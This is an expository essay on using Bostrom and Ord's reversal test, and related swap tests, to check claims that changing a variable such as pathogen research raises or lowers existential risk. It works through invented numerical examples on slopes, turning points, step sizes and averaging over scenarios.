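# The reversal test as a check on claims about what raises or lowers existential risk

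## What the reversal test is and how it applies to claims about risk

The reversal test checks whether an objection to a change rests on reasons or only on attachment to the present state of things. When someone objects to moving a quantity one way, the test is to ask them whether moving it the other way would be an improvement. If they say no to that as well, they need to explain why the current value is the best one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) introduced the method for a dispute in bioethics about raising human intelligence. It also works on claims about what makes human extinction more or less likely.

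For example, someone might claim that more research on dangerous pathogens raises the risk of human extinction, because every extra laboratory is another place from which an engineered virus could escape. A listener asks whether less of this research would lower the risk. The speaker may say yes, or may say no because the world would then meet the next pandemic without vaccines. The second answer may be right, but it implies that today's amount of research, which resulted from budget decisions made for all sorts of reasons, is safer than any amount close to it. That would be quite a coincidence, and the listener can ask what explains it.

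### The terms

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing well. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a stable world regime that permanently blocked all further technological change, even if nobody died early. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

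Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several candidates and finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disappearance of the species and the loss of its future prospects as two different claims. The difference matters for the reversal test because changing one variable can lower one risk while raising the other. A worldwide halt to new technology, for example, might make extinction less likely and permanent stagnation more likely. Someone who says that less technology would be both safer and more dangerous may be talking about two different risks.

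Claims about risk can also confuse the hazard rate with cumulative risk. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and it determines the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A hazard of 2 per cent a year for thirty years adds up to less than a hazard of 1 per cent a year for a hundred years, so a change that raises the hazard rate can still lower cumulative risk if it shortens the dangerous period enough.

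A directional claim says that raising a given variable raises or lowers a given risk, such as "more pathogen research makes extinction more likely". Toby Ord later coined a related pair of terms, described in *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. An existential risk factor increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor decreases it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that Ord's risk factors can be events or states of affairs. Many of these, such as a particular war, have no opposite, whereas the reversal test needs a quantity that can rise or fall from its current level.

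Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". An investor shows this bias if she keeps shares she would never buy today merely because she already owns them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found the pattern using questionnaires in *Status quo bias in decision making*. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with the error of judging an option better because it is the present one. They do not count mere fondness for what one already has, which may be a feeling rather than a mistake.

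The remaining terms describe how a risk moves with a variable.

- A relation is monotonic over a range if it never changes direction there. The chance of dying in a fall goes up with the height of the fall all the way from the first floor to the tenth.
- It is locally monotonic if this holds on some interval around the present value, whatever happens further away. A patient on half the dose she needs gets safer with slightly more and less safe with slightly less, though ten times the dose would kill her.
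- A turning point is a value at which the risk stops falling and starts rising, or the reverse. For the patient it is the dose beyond which extra medicine does more harm than good.
- A local optimum is a value from which small changes in either direction make things worse. A patient already on exactly the right dose is at one.

Let R(x) be the risk when the variable has the value x, and let x₀ be the present value. Then x₀ is a local optimum for safety if R(x) > R(x₀) for every other x close enough to x₀. This kind of turning point is a local minimum of R. A turning point can also be a local maximum, where a small change in either direction lowers the risk.

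### The test of 2006

Bostrom and Ord imagined a medically safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent, and asked only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can calculate the answer, because people are unsure what would happen and how to value it. They therefore rely on intuition, which can be biased. Critics of enhancement had worried that more intelligent people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Supporters suspected that these worries came from a dislike of the new, but critics could reply that supporters were biased in favour of the new. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between the two sides' intuitions.

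Their test has four steps:

1. Someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. In the original case, they think that raising intelligence would make the world worse.
2. The tester proposes the opposite change to the same quantity. Would some safe method of lowering intelligence make the world better?
3. If the objector rejects this too, the burden passes to the objector, who must explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter".
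4. If the objector has no good explanation, the tester has reason to suspect status quo bias.

The burden of proof shifts at the third step because only a few of the values a quantity could take can be local optima, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one of them.

The verdict at the fourth step is only a suspicion, and Bostrom and Ord say that defenders of the status quo can often meet the challenge. Elsewhere they go further and infer that if people's considered judgements change after they go through the test, status quo bias had affected their earlier judgements. This seems too quick, because the reverse question may raise a consideration the person had never thought about, and changing one's mind in response is not a sign of earlier bias.

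In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the burden of proof needs a clearer description, that Bostrom and Ord missed one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

### The double reversal test

An objector can answer the simple test by saying that change in either direction is disruptive or dangerous. Bostrom and Ord devised a longer version to address such answers and introduce it with a story.

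Bostrom and Ord imagine that a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and it will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord say people should surely take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish from the water, and everyone's brain will slowly recover. Because the therapy is permanent, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. They could stay as they are by pouring fresh poison into the water or having minor brain surgery, but Bostrom and Ord call that absurd.

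To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose average intelligence starts at 100 on some scale, the poison lowers it by 5 and the therapy raises it by 5. The average stays at 100 while the water is poisoned, then rises to 105 once the water is clean. Anyone who refuses to add new poison is choosing 105 over 100. But the therapy would also have raised the average to 105 if the water had always been clean. Bostrom and Ord therefore conclude that there is a strong prima facie case for the therapy even if no poison ever appears.

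In general form, the test starts with someone who thinks that increasing a quantity and decreasing it would both be bad. The tester asks them to suppose that an outside force threatens to move the quantity one way, and asks whether it would be good to offset the movement. If they say yes, the tester asks whether it would be good to undo the offset when the force is about to fade. If they say no, their answers support changing the quantity in the direction of the offset, even without the outside force.

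The trick works by distinguishing between two meanings of "status quo", the present value of the quantity and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. At the end of the story, people who want to keep the present value have to take the therapy, while people who want to keep the default have to let the poison fade and accept a new value. The same ambiguity appears in current disputes. In a remark that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean W. Ball, who signed a letter about the "pacing" of AI development, says he wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This is a slowdown only relative to the expected course of events, since development would still speed up from its present rate.

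Bostrom and Ord intend the double reversal test to account for four objections to the simple one. The first is that evolution has already set the trait at a good value. The second is that the burdens of transition would cancel out the gains. The third is the risk that unknown losses might outweigh unknown gains. The fourth comes from person-affecting ethics, which counts only benefits to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so creating better-off people is no gain in itself. Anyone who decides, all things considered, against adding new poison has supposedly weighed all four already.

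"All four" is a slight overstatement. People have already had the therapy by the time the poison fades, and they had it to avert a loss. Their refusal to undo it therefore does not show that five extra points alone would have been worth the trouble, although this matters less if the therapy is safe and cheap, as the scenario assumes. A reader may also recoil from poisoning a reservoir for reasons unrelated to the difference between 100 and 105. Bostrom and Ord concede that the distinction between acting and allowing may separate the two scenarios for people who do not judge by consequences alone, but they see no difference large enough to matter for people who do.

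The double test can also support keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, and being taller would bring no obvious benefit to justify refitting them. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be sensible to hand out growth hormone, and just as sensible to stop if the threat later went away. Someone who gives both answers has defended the present height consistently.

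### Two other tests with the same name

The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes the two tests from 2006 from what it calls an alternative reversal test. A clearer name for the alternative is the swap test, since one imagines that the proposed state is already the status quo and asks whether one would change to the actual one. A person wondering whether to move to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move to their current city. An investor deciding whether to sell an asset asks whether they would buy it if they did not own it.

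The best-known use of the swap test concerns the experience machine, an imaginary device Robert Nozick proposed in the 1970s that can give its user any experience they like. Most people say they would not plug in for life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated this as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, reverses the story. You learn that you have been living in such a machine, you visit reality and find it a bit duller, and you must choose whether to go back. If people prefer the life they already have in both stories, a love of reality cannot explain their choices.

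Weijers's swap test differs slightly from Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, although he says it amounts to the same thing. The reversal test involves three states (the present one, one with more of the quantity and one with less) and two comparisons. The swap test involves two states and makes the same comparison twice, from different starting points. It can therefore be used on yes-or-no choices, such as whether to plug in, where no opposite change exists.

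One could apply a swap to a claim about risk by supposing that the world already does twice as much pathogen research as it does now, and asking whether cutting it to today's level would make extinction less likely. Someone who says that doubling would raise the risk should say yes, unless they think the cut itself is dangerous. That answer doesn't cover what would happen below today's level, which is what Bostrom and Ord ask about.

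People in online debates also use "reversal test" much more loosely, to mean asking whether one would accept the same kind of argument if it favoured the other side. This version need not involve a variable. For example, someone who dismisses a story about an escaped virus as speculation might ask whether they would be as strict with an equally speculative story in which a vaccine saves everyone. Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, recommends a similar "double standard test", which Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) lists among her thought experiments. This is a good way to check whether someone applies the same standard of evidence to both sides, but a person can do that perfectly and still believe, for no reason they can give, that the present amount of research is the safest.

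### From "is it good?" to "does it raise the risk?"

Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences overall, whereas a directional claim concerns only one consequence, the chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose the critic of pathogen research answers the reverse question by saying, "No, I wouldn't want less of it, because it also gives us treatments for ordinary diseases." In the original test, the critic would still have to explain why the current amount of research is about right. In the risk version, the reply doesn't answer the question, because a person can consistently believe that less research would lower the risk of extinction and still not want less research.

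Bostrom proposes that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb and grants that "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". The best amount of something can therefore differ from the safest amount, so anyone applying the test to a claim about risk has to ask only how a change would affect risk.

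The likely error is also different when the claim is about risk. Status quo bias is a preference, whereas a directional claim is a belief, and someone who believes that more of X and less of X would each raise the risk may not prefer the present at all. They may instead have counted the dangers each change would add without subtracting the dangers it would remove. Bostrom and Ord insist that an estimate of risk include both. They write that greater intelligence may create new dangers, but it may also help people fight pandemics or anticipate threats that nobody yet understands.

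Someone who faces the reverse question about a risk can reply in four ways. The simplest is to accept the reverse claim. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he values being "open to the unbidden" and who seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits. They say his view may pass the test. A critic of pathogen research who says that less of it would be safer also passes, but must then defend that second claim against people who worry that less research would hold back vaccines.

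They can instead give a reason why the turning point is near the present value. Saying that too little and too much of a thing are both bad shows only that the risk turns somewhere, and it is true of nearly everything. Bostrom and Ord's example of a good reason is that natural selection has had both time and cause to tune the ratio of heart size to body size. For pathogen research, a comparable reason might be that an agency had spent decades adjusting the amount of research in response to accidents and outbreaks.

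A person can also defend opposing both changes by pointing to an asymmetry between them, without claiming that the present value is the safest. For example, closing a laboratory may scatter its staff and samples, while opening one does not. This danger comes from the closure itself, however safe a smaller programme would be once it was running. Someone who objects to expansion because of what a larger programme would do, and to cuts because of what the process of cutting would do, is making two separate arguments.

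Finally, they can drop the claim, either by changing sides or by admitting that they do not know which way the effect runs. The US President's Council on Bioethics could have done this in its report *Beyond Therapy*. After raising many misgivings about longer lives, its members wondered whether life spans had already grown too long. They then wrote that they would not favour shortening life, but that they did not consider the present life span ideal either, and soon left the subject. Bostrom and Ord rightly object that if the council thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it owed its readers an argument. Denying that the present life span is ideal does not explain why a change in either direction would be a mistake.

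The reversal test evaluates an argument, and passing or failing it does not by itself show whether a change raises or lowers risk. Suppose one person says that more pathogen research would raise the risk of extinction and less would lower it, while another says the opposite. Both pass, but they cannot both be right. A third person, who opposes both more and less research but cannot say why, fails, even though the present amount might happen to be safer than any amount near it. The failure is a reason to stop relying on that person's argument. Finding out whether more research raises or lowers the risk requires evidence about how often laboratories leak, how bad the leaks could be, and how much the research helps to stop outbreaks that start elsewhere.

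## When the reverse claim follows: the whole range or only the neighbourhood of the present value

If more pathogen research raises the risk of extinction, whether less of it would lower the risk depends on the size of the changes and on the shape of R(x), the risk at each value x of the variable (here, the amount of research). For small changes, we only need to know which way the curve slopes at the present value x₀, but for large ones we need to know the curve all the way out to the values being compared.

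### Small changes

The slope of R at x₀, written R′(x₀), is the number that the ratio (R(x₀ + h) − R(x₀)) / h approaches as the step h shrinks towards zero. If the slope is positive, the ratio is positive for every small enough step, so the numerator has the same sign as h. A small rise in x (positive h) therefore raises the risk, and a small cut (negative h) lowers it.

Therefore, if a little more of something raises the risk, and the curve has a nonzero slope at the present value x₀, a little less lowers it. This doesn't depend on the risk at values far from x₀. A world with no pathogen research might be defenceless, but that doesn't show that a 1 per cent cut would raise the risk. Local monotonicity is sufficient for a claim about small changes, but slightly more than necessary, because the claim compares nearby values only with x₀, not with each other.

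The slope alone doesn't show how small a change has to be for this to work. That depends on how fast the curve bends.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the risk in per cent is R(x) = 5 + 0.1(x − 40)², and the present value of x is x₀ = 50. The formula makes sense only for x between about 10 and 70, since outside that range it gives risks above 100 per cent.

| Value of x | Risk (per cent) | Difference from now (percentage points) |
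|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | +30 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | −10 |
| 49 | 13.1 | −1.9 |
| 50 (now) | 15 | – |
| 51 | 17.1 | +2.1 |
| 60 | 45 | +30 |

At 50 the curve slopes upwards, so a higher x is riskier and a slightly lower x is safer. As x falls, the risk drops until x reaches 40, then rises. At 30 the risk is back to today's level, and below 30 it is higher. The reverse claim therefore holds for cuts of less than 20 and fails for larger ones.

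Suppose the present value is 50, which is not a local optimum, and someone correctly says that moving to either 60 or 20 would raise the risk. A tester who concludes that this person must think 50 is the best value is mistaken. The tester should have asked about smaller decreases, such as to 49 or 45.

Even where the reverse claim holds, the two opposite effects can be quite different in size. For example, a rise of 10 might add 30 points of risk, while a cut of 10 removes only 10. Good evidence that doubling a programme would be a disaster therefore doesn't show that shrinking it would improve safety by a comparable amount.

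The limit of 20 comes from a general formula. Let s be the slope at x₀ and c the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. For a quadratic curve,

R(x₀ − h) = R(x₀) − sh + ½ch².

With s and c both positive, a cut of h lowers the risk as long as ½ch² is smaller than sh, that is, as long as

h < 2s/c.

In the example, s = 2 and c = 0.2, so the limit is 4/0.2 = 20. The turning point is s/c = 10 away, so the reverse claim holds for cuts up to twice that distance. If the present value were 41 instead of 50, the slope would be only 0.2 and the reverse claim would fail for any cut above 2.

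If c is negative, the curve gets steeper as x falls, so a cut of any size lowers the risk. The original claim then has a limit, because a rise of more than 2s/|c| would take x over a peak and down to a risk lower than today's. Real curves are not exactly quadratic, but a similar bound holds. If the second derivative never exceeds some positive number M between x₀ − h and x₀, a cut of size h lowers the risk whenever h is less than 2s/M.

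This limit is hard to use in practice, since people who argue about existential risk seldom know the slope, let alone the second derivative. But it shows which facts would settle an argument about a large cut. The reverse claim is more likely to hold when the slope is steeper and the bend gentler.

### Large changes and arguments from an extreme

If we know only that raising x by 10 would raise the risk, we can't conclude that cutting x by 30 would lower it unless we also know that the curve doesn't turn in between. Monotonicity over the whole range from x₀ − 30 to x₀ + 10 guarantees this. The conclusion can still be true when the curve does turn. In the worked example, a cut of 15 goes past the turning point at 40 and still lowers the risk to 7.5 per cent. But to know this, we need to know how fast the risk rises again below 40, and we can't work that out from the direction of the curve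 at 50.

Arguments from an extreme use a comparison with an extreme case to support a claim about small changes. They usually say that because there would be no risk with none of X, more X means more risk. For example, a world without nuclear weapons can't have a nuclear war. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is zero when two rivals have no weapons, 2 per cent when each has ten, and 1 per cent when each has a thousand. The chance might be highest at ten because a surprise attack could destroy an arsenal that small, which would tempt each side to strike first. Abolishing the weapons would then be safest, but cutting each arsenal from a thousand to ten would double the chance of war.

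If R(0) is lower than R(x₀), the curve must rise somewhere between 0 and x₀, but not necessarily at x₀. Inferring "slightly less would be safer" from "none would be safest" therefore requires either that risk rises over the whole range from zero to the present value or that there is separate evidence about the slope today. Arguments in the opposite direction have the same gap. A world with no medical research would be helpless against a new plague, but that doesn't show that another laboratory would make anyone safer.

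The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg calls a related mistake "false linearity". Mother Jones' *Is Math Liberal?* recounts one of his examples, a 2010 blog post in which a scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked why President Obama wanted to make America more like Sweden when the Swedes were trying to be less like Sweden. If prosperity falls in a straight line as the welfare state grows, at least one country must be moving the wrong way. Ellenberg points out that prosperity may instead peak at a welfare state larger than America's and smaller than Sweden's, in which case both countries could be right.

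A directional claim about existential risk therefore has to state its starting point. A claim that was true fifty years ago may be false today because the starting point has changed. Two people who seem to disagree about whether X is dangerous may have different starting points in mind. If they agree on the curve and disagree only about where the world is on it now, they should look for evidence about x₀.

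### How likely is it that both directions are worse?

The burden of proof in the reversal test depends on local optima being rare. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a wavy curve on which arrows mark the few local optima. These are peaks because the curve shows how good the consequences are, whereas on a curve of risk they would be valleys.

If x can vary continuously and the curve has three valleys, a value chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on the bottom of one. The same is true of any other point named in advance, so the argument, taken literally, proves too much. It is more useful to ask how likely the present value is to lie so close to the bottom of a valley that a change of a given size in either direction would raise the risk. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less definite for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to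 contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

It is possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that around a turning point m the curve is roughly quadratic, R(x) = R(m) + a(x − m)², with a positive at a valley and negative at a peak. Write d for the distance x₀ − m. Then:

- a rise of h changes the risk by a(h² + 2dh);
- a cut of h changes the risk by a(h² − 2dh).

These have the same sign exactly when |d| is less than h/2. So for each turning point there is a stretch of length h, centred on that point, in which both changes push the risk the same way. With k turning points that are well apart, these stretches cover a total length of hk. If x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, the chance that it falls in one of them is about

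hk/L.

For three turning points and a range of 100, this gives 3 per cent for steps of 1 and 30 per cent for steps of 10. The second figure is rough because a step of 10 can reach 15 units from a turning point, and three neighbourhoods of that size cover most of the range.

This counts peaks as well as valleys, but both changes raise the risk only around a valley. Valleys and peaks alternate along a smooth curve, so roughly half the turning points are valleys. The chance that both changes raise the risk is therefore about 1.5 per cent for steps of 1 and 15 per cent for steps of 10.

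The size of the steps greatly affects how suspicious a tester should be. Suppose a panel judges 1,000 unrelated variables of this kind. With steps of 1, an increase and a decrease would both raise the risk for about 15 of them. The panel recognises all 15 but, out of bias or carelessness, also says that both directions are worse for a tenth of the remaining 985. When it gives that answer, it is right only about 13 per cent of the time. With steps of 10, there are about 150 true cases and 85 mistaken ones, so the same panel is right about 64 per cent of the time. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how an answer that deserves suspicion when the steps are small can be more likely true than false when they are large.

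The estimate of hk/L depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the present value is unrelated to the shape of the curve. If natural selection or a careful regulator has been pushing the variable towards safety, the chance that it is near a valley is much higher than hk/L.

It also assumes that we can estimate the number of turning points. For many risks the natural guess is one, a minimum with too little on one side and too much on the other. The chance of being close to it is then h/L, or 1 per cent for a step of 1 in a range of 100. With twenty turning points, the chance would be 20 per cent for the same step.

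The choice of scale matters too. Spending on pathogen research could in principle be a thousandth of what it is now or a thousand times as much, and it is unclear whether "equally likely to be anywhere" should mean equal chances for each extra million dollars or for each doubling. The scale also affects which changes count as opposites. The opposite of doubling could be halving or cutting to zero. In the worked example, halving x from 50 to 25 raises the risk to 27.5 per cent, while cutting it by a fifth lowers the risk to 5 per cent. This problem disappears for small enough changes, since a curve that slopes upwards in dollars also slopes upwards in doublings.

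Finally, the estimate assumes a smooth curve. On a smooth curve, shrinking the step makes it ever less likely that both directions are worse. On a sufficiently jagged one, it doesn't help at all. Mathematicians have studied this with fractional Brownian motion, a family of random curves that are jagged at every scale. A number H between 0 and 1 sets how rough they are, with lower values being rougher. Take three equally spaced points on such a curve. The chance that the curve changes direction at the middle one is

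1 − (2/π) arcsin(2^(H−1)),

a formula given in *Ordinal Patterns in Long-Range Dependent Time Series* (2019). Sinn and Keller (2008), in *Estimation of ordinal pattern probabilities in fractional Brownian motion*, explain that the spacing between the points makes no difference. At H = ½, which is an ordinary random walk, the chance is 50 per cent however close together the points are. Even at H = 0.9, where the curve is much less rough, it is about 23 per cent. Half of these turns are valleys, so if risk behaved like a random walk, a person who said that both directions were worse would be right a quarter of the time, for any step.

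Most curves of existential risk are probably much smoother than that. It would be odd if the 501st laboratory made the world more dangerous, the 502nd safer and the 503rd more dangerous again. A total of many small contributions tends to change gradually. But smoothness is still an assumption, and it is least secure for variables that involve a few big events, such as the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

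### Why the step size matters: the case of body temperature

A dispute on the web forum LessWrong, titled *is the reversal test overrated*, shows what goes wrong when the step is too large. Its example was body temperature. Nobody wants to be much hotter or much colder, and it would be silly to call that status quo bias. One commenter replied that the example misused the test, and separated two versions of it. In the marginal version, the tester asks about raising or lowering body temperature by a small amount. In the counterfactual version, the tester asks whether someone who rejects a rise of 50 degrees would also reject being cooled down if their body had always been 50 degrees hotter. In the commenter's view, the tester rightly loses the argument in both versions.

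The original poster thought he had been using the marginal version all along. The commenter replied that the difference was the size of the change. For the marginal version to make sense, the change should be small compared with the variable's usual values, for example months rather than years of life, or single degrees of temperature.

The rule that |d| must be less than h/2 explains why. Human body temperature is about 37 degrees Celsius. A change of 50 degrees either way would be fatal, and would still be fatal if the healthiest temperature were 36 or 38. By the quadratic rule, a change of that size is worse in both directions for anyone within 25 degrees of the best temperature, which includes every living person. The answers therefore don't show whether someone is at the optimum or has a fever. With a one-degree change, both directions are worse only for someone within half a degree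 of the best temperature.

A person of normal temperature will still rightly reject both one-degree changes. Another participant pointed out that Bostrom and Ord had allowed for this with their argument from evolutionary adaptation. The test works here, because it requires a good reason for rejecting both changes and one exists. Someone else added that even when the present level is right, it helps to identify the forces that hold it there, because we can then ask whether those forces should change.

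The counterfactual version is a form of the swap test, and the post's writer had a good objection to it. He said that a creature whose brain had always run smoothly at a temperature 50 degrees higher would not really be him, and he didn't feel able to speak for it. The swap test is supposed to keep the curve fixed and move the starting point, but imagining a body that works at 87 degrees changes the curve as well. The same can happen with risk. A world that had always done a hundred times as much pathogen research would presumably have built different laboratories and different safety agencies, so its people's views on cutting that research would tell us little about expanding ours.

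A tester should therefore state the size of the change and use the same size in both directions. The change has to be large enough for people to reason about its effect, but small compared with the likely distance to the nearest turning point.

### Kinks, flat stretches and peaks

At the lowest point of a smooth risk curve, the slope is zero, so small changes add very little risk. In the worked example, moving from 40 to 41 adds only 0.1 points of risk, whereas moving from 50 to 51 adds 2.1. So someone who says that even a small change in either direction would be seriously dangerous is claiming more than that the present value is best. For a change of 1 in either direction to add 2 points, the curve would have to bend twenty times as sharply as in the example, or have a kink.

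A kink is a point where the slope changes abruptly. The curve R(x) = 15 + 2|x − 50| has one at 50, where it stops falling by 2 points per unit and starts rising by 2. If the present value is 50, any change adds risk in proportion to its size. A kink at a random place is no more likely to fall at the present value than a smooth valley is, but some kinks are at the present value for a reason. Bostrom and Ord mention one such case in a footnote about inequality. If a person's welfare is exactly average, making that person better or worse off creates inequality. Something similar would hold for two rival powers if the risk of war depended only on the gap between their forces. If their forces were equal, strengthening or weakening either side would raise the risk.

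A threshold can make a claim true in one direction only. Suppose a laboratory's air filters can handle up to 100 experiments a week, and it now runs exactly 100. More experiments would let germs escape, but fewer would make the air no cleaner. Increasing the number therefore raises the risk, but reducing it doesn't lower the risk, even though the risk curve never reverses direction. The argument from the slope doesn't apply because the curve's slope is different below and above 100. A present value exactly at the threshold wouldn't be a strange coincidence, since people who pay for expensive equipment tend to use all of its capacity.

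Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can restore the reverse claim. Suppose that crossing a threshold in x adds 20 percentage points to a risk of 5 per cent, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. At x = 50, there is an even chance that the world has already crossed it, so the estimated risk is 15 per cent. Moving to 51 raises the estimate to 16 per cent, and moving to 49 lowers it to 14. A one-unit move has only a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold and otherwise has no effect, but the estimated risk still rises and falls smoothly with x. If crossing the threshold would have had visible effects and nobody has seen any, the threshold must lie above 50, so the estimate drops to 5 per cent and lowering x would not reduce it.

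A flat stretch is a range in which the variable makes no difference to the risk. If the risk is constant from 40 to 60 and climbs on both sides, and the present value is 50, someone can truthfully say that small changes don't matter and that large changes in either direction would be dangerous. This position doesn't require the kind of coincidence Bostrom and Ord had in mind, because a fifth of a range of 100 is flat and x₀ could easily lie in it. But the same person can't consistently say that a small rise would be dangerous.

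If the present value lies at a peak of risk, a small change in either direction makes the world safer. With the invented numbers for nuclear weapons, two rivals with about ten each would be at such a peak, since they would be safer with either none or a thousand. Some economic models of growth also have a hazard rate that rises and then falls. Someone who thinks the present value lies at a peak is not attached to the status quo, so it makes no sense to accuse them of status quo bias. But a random value is no more likely to lie near a peak than near a valley, and the claim that any change would be an improvement needs a reason just as much as the claim that any change would be harmful. The claim is also awkward in practice, because people who want more of X and people who want less can both be right about the risk, and a compromise between them would leave the world at the most dangerous point.

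### On average or in every scenario

"More X raises the risk" can mean that X raises the risk on average, over all the ways the world might turn out, or in every one of them. The same distinction applies to medical treatments. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, call a treatment monotonic only if it harms nobody, so that no patient who would have recovered without it stays ill because of it. A positive average effect in a trial doesn't establish this, because the average effect is the share of patients the treatment helps minus the share it harms. An effect of 11 points could mean that it helps 11 per cent and harms nobody, or that it helps 31 per cent and harms 20 per cent.

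They give an invented example about a drug for depression. In a randomised trial, 58 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 47 per cent without it. The manufacturer says the drug can't prolong anyone's depression. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 60 per cent take the drug, and only 38 per cent of all patients recover. The trial shows that 47 per cent would recover if nobody took the drug. So at least 9 per cent of patients would have recovered without it but did not. They must all have taken the drug, since patients who don't take it fare exactly as they would if it didn't exist. The drug therefore harms at least 9 per cent of patients, even though it helps on average.

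A claim about existential risk can be an average over possible scenarios. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that laboratory leaks are the main danger and a 20 per cent chance that a natural pandemic is. In the leak scenario, one more unit of pathogen research adds 2 points of risk. In the pandemic scenario, it removes 3 points because it speeds up vaccines. On average, the extra unit adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If cutting one unit has an equal and opposite effect in each scenario, the cut removes 1 point on average, so the reverse claim holds even though there is a 20 per cent chance that the cut would raise risk.

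R(x) is a probability, so it already averages over scenarios, and a directional claim requires only that the average move one way. A vivid story in which less research leads to disaster therefore shows only that less research would not be safer in every scenario. To refute the claim that it would be safer on average, one would have to argue that such scenarios are likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the others. Conversely, establishing that less research would be safer on average does not establish that cutting it could do no harm.

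The average can also change direction when people learn something new, even if x stays where it is. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, study diagrams that record only whether one thing makes another more or less likely. When the direction depends on another factor, people usually mark the link with a question mark. Bolt and her colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because the overall effect in any state of knowledge is positive, negative or zero. They propose recording it as a "situational sign" and updating it as evidence arrives.

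In their made-up example, a training session makes fit people more likely to feel well and unfit people less likely. If we know only that a person has a 40 per cent chance of being fit, the probability of feeling well is 39 per cent after training and 51 per cent without it, so training does harm on average. If a test then shows that the person is fit, training helps. The pathogen example works the same way. If the chance that a natural pandemic is the main danger rose from 20 to 50 per cent, an extra unit of research would change the risk by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 points. A critic who had rightly said that more research raised the risk would now have to say that it lowered it, even though the amount of research had not changed.

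## Good reasons for rejecting a change in both directions

A good reason for rejecting both more and less of something may not show that the present amount is the safest. The reason may be the drawbacks of a change or the danger of making it, and someone who gives such a reason can still believe that less would be safer.

### When safety costs too much

Suppose that one more unit of pathogen research raises the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, and one unit less lowers it by the same amount. A critic of the research counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 on some scale of value, so she counts 0.2 points of risk as a loss of 2. The research also produces treatments for ordinary diseases. The last unit that scientists now carry out yields treatments worth 3, but the next one would yield only 1, because they have already taken up the most promising projects.

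| Change | Effect on risk (percentage points) | Value of the change in risk | Value of treatments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more | +0.2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| One unit less | −0.2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The critic is right, by her own values, to reject both changes. Her directional claim is still true, and so is its reverse. Someone who tells her "you don't want less research, so you can't really think it's dangerous" is inferring her belief about one consequence from a preference based on all of them.

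She still has to answer the original test, which is about overall value, by explaining why the value of treatments drops from 3 to 1 exactly at the present amount of research. If it fell gradually, say from 2.1 for the last unit to 1.9 for the next, both changes would still be worse, but only by 0.1, and the choice would hardly matter. A funding agency that had carefully weighed treatments against danger might have stopped near that point, but otherwise it would be luck that research had stopped there.

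Her refusal also limits how much expected harm she can consistently attribute to the added risk. If she counted extinction as a loss of 10,000, removing 0.2 points of risk would be worth 20, and she should accept the cut unless the last unit of research produced treatments worth more than that. People who think extinction is overwhelmingly bad can therefore rarely defend a refusal this way. When such a person refuses a cut, that is some evidence that they think it would lower risk only slightly, but no evidence that they think it would raise risk.

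### What the variable is tuned for

A better defence of the present value is that something has been adjusting it, as natural selection adjusted the size of the human heart. Bostrom and Ord don't accept this defence for intelligence. A trait that once helped people can later harm them, as a craving for sugar does now that food is easy to get. Trade-offs also change. A bigger brain uses more energy, which mattered more when people often went hungry, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal before caesarean sections were possible. Evolution may also have missed a good design that required several mutations at once. And it selects for reproduction, which can reward cheating and cruelty. The argument from evolution therefore works only if the trait does the same job as it did in the distant past, the trade-offs are the same, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped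 people reproduce also makes their lives go well.

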